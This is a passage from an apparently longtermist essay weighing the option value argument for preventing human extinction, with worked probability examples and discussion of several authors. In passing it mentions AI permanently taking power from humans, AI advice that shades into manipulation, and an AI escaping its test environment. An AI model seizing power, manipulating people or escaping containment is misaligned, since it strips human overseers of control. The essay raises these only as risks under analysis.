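Value of survival = 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (1 − s) × (−100) = −20 + 60s

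| Chance of repair (s) | Value of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | −20 |
| 0.05 | −17 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +10 |
| 1 | +40 |

Someone who thinks the future will probably be bad can therefore still want humanity to survive if the chance of repair is above one in three. This is the option value argument's greatest strength, because it could persuade people who doubt that K is positive.

The break-even point depends on what we assume about repair. If people could turn a bad future into a good one instead of merely ending the harm, survival would be worthwhile whenever s was above about 17%. If the bad future did 20 units of harm before anyone repaired it, s would have to be above about 42%. If people would mistakenly ruin a quarter of the good futures while trying to improve them, s would have to be above 50%.

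Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine one option for later people, which is to decide not to settle space. To decide this for moral reasons, they would need good enough values and a good enough understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to act on their conclusion despite strong economic incentives to settle, and stop every group that wanted to go ahead, since a single group could start alone. If we treat values, understanding, and the will and coordination to act as three independent and equally likely requirements, each would need a nearly 70% chance of being met to give a one-in-three chance of meeting all three.

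Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled the option using a 90% confidence interval of −0.9 to +0.9 for the value of the future. They found that the option was worth 0.07, which they call fairly moderate. For comparison, the option would be worth about 0.22 if the value of the future followed a bell curve centred on zero and later people always made the right decision.

### When repair is least likely

The usual objection is that the worst futures are the least likely to be repaired. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* asks why a terrible society would be terrible if its people were able and motivated to reflect carefully and put things right. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly expect most of the harm across possible futures to occur in those run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, which would make worse decisions than we would.

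An average chance of repair can hide this problem. Suppose half the bad futures are mildly bad, worth −20, and people repair 95% of them. The other half are terrible, worth −180, and people repair 5% of them. The average bad future is still worth −100, and the average chance of repair is 50%. But the value of survival is now:

0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.05 × (−20) + 0.3 × 0.95 × (−180) = −11.6

Survival was worth +10 when every bad future had a 50% chance of repair. That value changes only because people repair the slightly harmful futures and fail to repair the very harmful ones.

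Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, thinks people who follow the argument would be relying on wise descendants in the situation where there is least to worry about. If thoughtful, altruistic people who are willing to change their minds end up in control, most of the bad futures have already been averted. He worries more about futures in which things go wrong unexpectedly and pass a point of no return.

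One reader of the post went further and argued that careful reflection could itself lead to something awful, because many people value harsh retribution or would accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips might reflect at length on whether to make them green or blue without ever questioning that goal. The same reader thought the argument worked best for an individual keeping her own options open, since humanity as a whole may not choose as she would.

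Another reader said that keeping options open also keeps the worst ones open, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think option value is very unlikely to be negative. They disagree partly because they define option value differently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mean only the option not to settle space, while the reader means everything that survival makes possible, including losing control.

Gloor himself gives some replies to the objection. Even after a long reflection, some risk of terrible outcomes would remain to be reduced. Later people might also discover something that changes how we should think about those risks. And if many people eventually conclude that creating happiness matters a great deal, the future will probably contain more of it than we would now expect. He thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, but not enough to make it a top priority for someone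 who gives such optimistic moral views only a 1% to 20% chance.

One reader fairly complained that people might take the post's title to mean that keeping options open is never worthwhile. Survival by itself may leave people with few options, but we could respond by working to raise s, for example by making it harder for a government to become impossible to remove. In the simple formula, raising s from 5% to 40% changes the value of survival from −17 to +4. The post doesn't recommend making extinction more likely, and concludes that some effort should go into improving the future in which humanity survives.

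### Whether open options avoid the question of welfare

Another defence of the argument is that keeping options open is good whatever people do with them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded the AI safety training programme ML4Good, argued for this view on the Effective Altruism Forum in an exchange with Jim Buhler.

The exchange began on 3 March 2025 with the post *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (Buhler, 2025). Buhler argued that beliefs about how to improve the far future depend on "judgment calls", meaning intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. Our ancestors could die if they reasoned badly about everyday matters, so evolution favoured some ability to reason well. But nobody died from misjudging an action's effects over millions of years, so Buhler concluded that we have no good reason to trust our intuitions about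 those effects.

He thought the option value argument also needed judgment calls, because it assumes three things:

- People in the future will be more confident than we are about whether humanity's survival is good.
- They will be right.
- The good we do by keeping humanity alive, if they find that survival is good, is greater than the harm we do if they find that it is bad. This has to take into account that they might be able to undo our mistake.

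Segerie replied on 1 January 2026. He separated the question of whether we can make extinction less likely, which he considered empirical and tractable, from the question of whether doing so is good. On the second question, he argued that extinction and survival aren't symmetrical, because only survival preserves the possibility of correcting our mistakes. He said this was a claim about preserving people's ability to act and solve problems, not about the total welfare in the universe. He also argued that civilisation might collapse if everyone decided they were clueless, so we need a way to overcome paralysis, and preserving options is a principled one.

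Buhler replied the next day that this still depended on a hidden claim about welfare. If we care about the welfare of all sentient beings, he argued, we should want to preserve options only if we expect people to use them to make things better. Someone could instead value the existence of humans or their descendants for its own sake, but they should then be open that welfare is no longer their only concern and explain why their choice isn't arbitrary. To avoid paralysis, he preferred something like bracketing, and gave the example of reducing the suffering of animals we can help now. Segerie thanked him for the comment on 10 January, and neither took the discussion further.

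Buhler is right about the logic. The key to a gun cabinet gives someone more options, but whether that is good for her neighbours depends on what she is likely to do. Segerie's question about whether we can reduce the risk is also harder to answer than he suggests, because nobody can observe the probability of extinction and people disagree about which policies lower it.

The charge of arbitrariness is weaker. Frick and Scheffler give reasons to value humanity's survival that don't depend on total welfare, and they are unlikely to accept that every departure from total welfare needs special justification. If either is right, Segerie can say that survival is good without predicting how people will use their options. He would still have to decide how to weigh that good against the suffering of animals or digital minds, and keeping options open doesn't help him do that.

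### Aiming for a society that can steer itself

MacAskill's idea of "viatopia" responds to some of these problems. He used the word in August 2025, in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*. His essay *Viatopia*, published on 7 January 2026, defines it as an intermediate state of society "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". The long reflection is one form it could take.

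MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but can see that a good education will keep her options open. Similarly, we may be able to tell which conditions would help a society find a good future even if we don't know what that future is.

MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society and trying to build it. People have done so since Plato, and many of their utopias now look appalling. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". He thinks that won't be enough as superintelligence arrives, because many huge problems will arise at once and people will need some way to choose between them.

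To describe viatopia, MacAskill adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which people want whatever their other goals. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, an ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help people choose well, such as keeping a wide range of futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values and arranging public debate so that people come to accept better arguments over time.

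Survival is therefore one part of viatopia, and people would work on it alongside the other parts. This approach avoids the main weakness of the option value argument because it aims to preserve both humanity and its ability to repair mistakes.

But some of the conditions conflict. More technology could make catastrophe more likely. MacAskill also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, which could make a mistake in the original design permanent. He asks whether we should speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and says we can't decide this by solving problems one at a time. We can't decide it from the list of conditions either, because the list includes both abundance and safety. He calls the list provisional and leaves the details to later essays.

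Viatopia also depends on judgment calls. In the comments on Buhler's post, OscarD suggested that making institutions wiser and people more cooperative should be good in most futures, even if we don't know which future is best. Buhler asked him to imagine someone equally well informed who thought such a measure would do slightly more harm than good. If the two agreed on all the relevant facts, only their intuitions could explain the disagreement. OscarD accepted that such disagreements happen, but thought someone who considers a measure 53% likely to help still has a reason to support it. People who won't act on guesses like that have no more reason to aim for viatopia than to put survival first.

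### If AI closes the choices before reflection begins

Plans for a long reflection assume that the important choices will still be open when people have finished thinking. Advanced AI makes this doubtful. DiGiovanni, in a passage quoted in the post on option value, describes two ways people could lose those choices. If they settle space before they have reflected together, their civilisations may be too far apart to coordinate afterwards. Or AI might permanently take power away from humans, leaving them with nothing to decide even if they survived.

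We can add this to the example by splitting s into two parts:

s = c × r

Here c is the chance that the choices are still open when people begin to reflect, and r is the chance that they then reach the right conclusion and act on it. In the example, survival is worthwhile only if s is above one in three. If c is 50%, r has to be above two in three. If c is below one in three, even an r of 100% isn't enough.

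The timing makes this worse. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people slow AI development, there is no time for even a short reflection beforehand, let alone one lasting centuries. People would have to reflect alongside such systems, and perhaps rely on them for advice. Good advice might raise r, but if people couldn't tell it from manipulation, the AI would in effect be making the decision.

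Slowing AI down could raise c by giving people more time. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that lapse unless countries renew them, which could also raise c. These measures would help mainly by stopping the first people with the power to make a permanent decision from making it immediately.

DiGiovanni adds that it may be easier to ensure that AIs don't cause vast suffering than to ensure that they never want to take power from us. If so, concern for option value doesn't automatically favour work on preventing extinction by AI, because either kind of work might do more to avoid the worst futures.

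### Survival first, or both together

The possibility that choices will become unavailable also affects when to work on the quality of the future. Suppose P is 80% and K is 10. A team could raise P to 84%, but only this decade, because that is when the danger comes. It could also negotiate rules about who owns space, which would raise K to 11. If it leaves the rules until next decade, the chance that anyone can still change them is c.

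The team could instead divide its time. Because the easiest work comes first, it would get three-quarters of each gain this decade, raising P to 83% and K to 10.75, and would finish the rules next decade if it still could. The table gives the expected value of the future, P × K, under each plan.

| Chance that the rules can wait (c) | Survival first, rules later | Both together | Rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
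| 100% | 9.24 | 9.13 | 8.80 |
| 50% | 8.82 | 9.03 | 8.80 |
| 0% | 8.40 | 8.92 | 8.80 |

If the rules can certainly wait, the team should put survival first, because it loses nothing by leaving the rules until later. If the chance that they can wait is below about 83%, the team does better to work on both. If next decade will certainly be too late for the rules, putting survival first is the worst of the three plans.

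The figures are invented, and the result depends on the team doing the easiest work first. If splitting its time gave the team only half of each gain, doing both wouldn't be the best plan in any row. Rules about space might also be much harder to negotiate than the example assumes, which would favour working on survival.

The two kinds of work also make each other more valuable, since raising P does more good when K is higher, and improving K does more good when humanity is likelier to survive. Someone who thinks bad futures are likely and hard to repair may even have reason to reverse the usual order of putting survival first. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of repair, making survival more likely does harm until the chance of repair rises above one in three.

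Working on both doesn't mean each person has to do both. An engineer who knows how to stop an AI from escaping its test environment would probably waste her time drafting a space treaty. The comparison matters more to governments and large foundations, which can fund both kinds of work in the same year.
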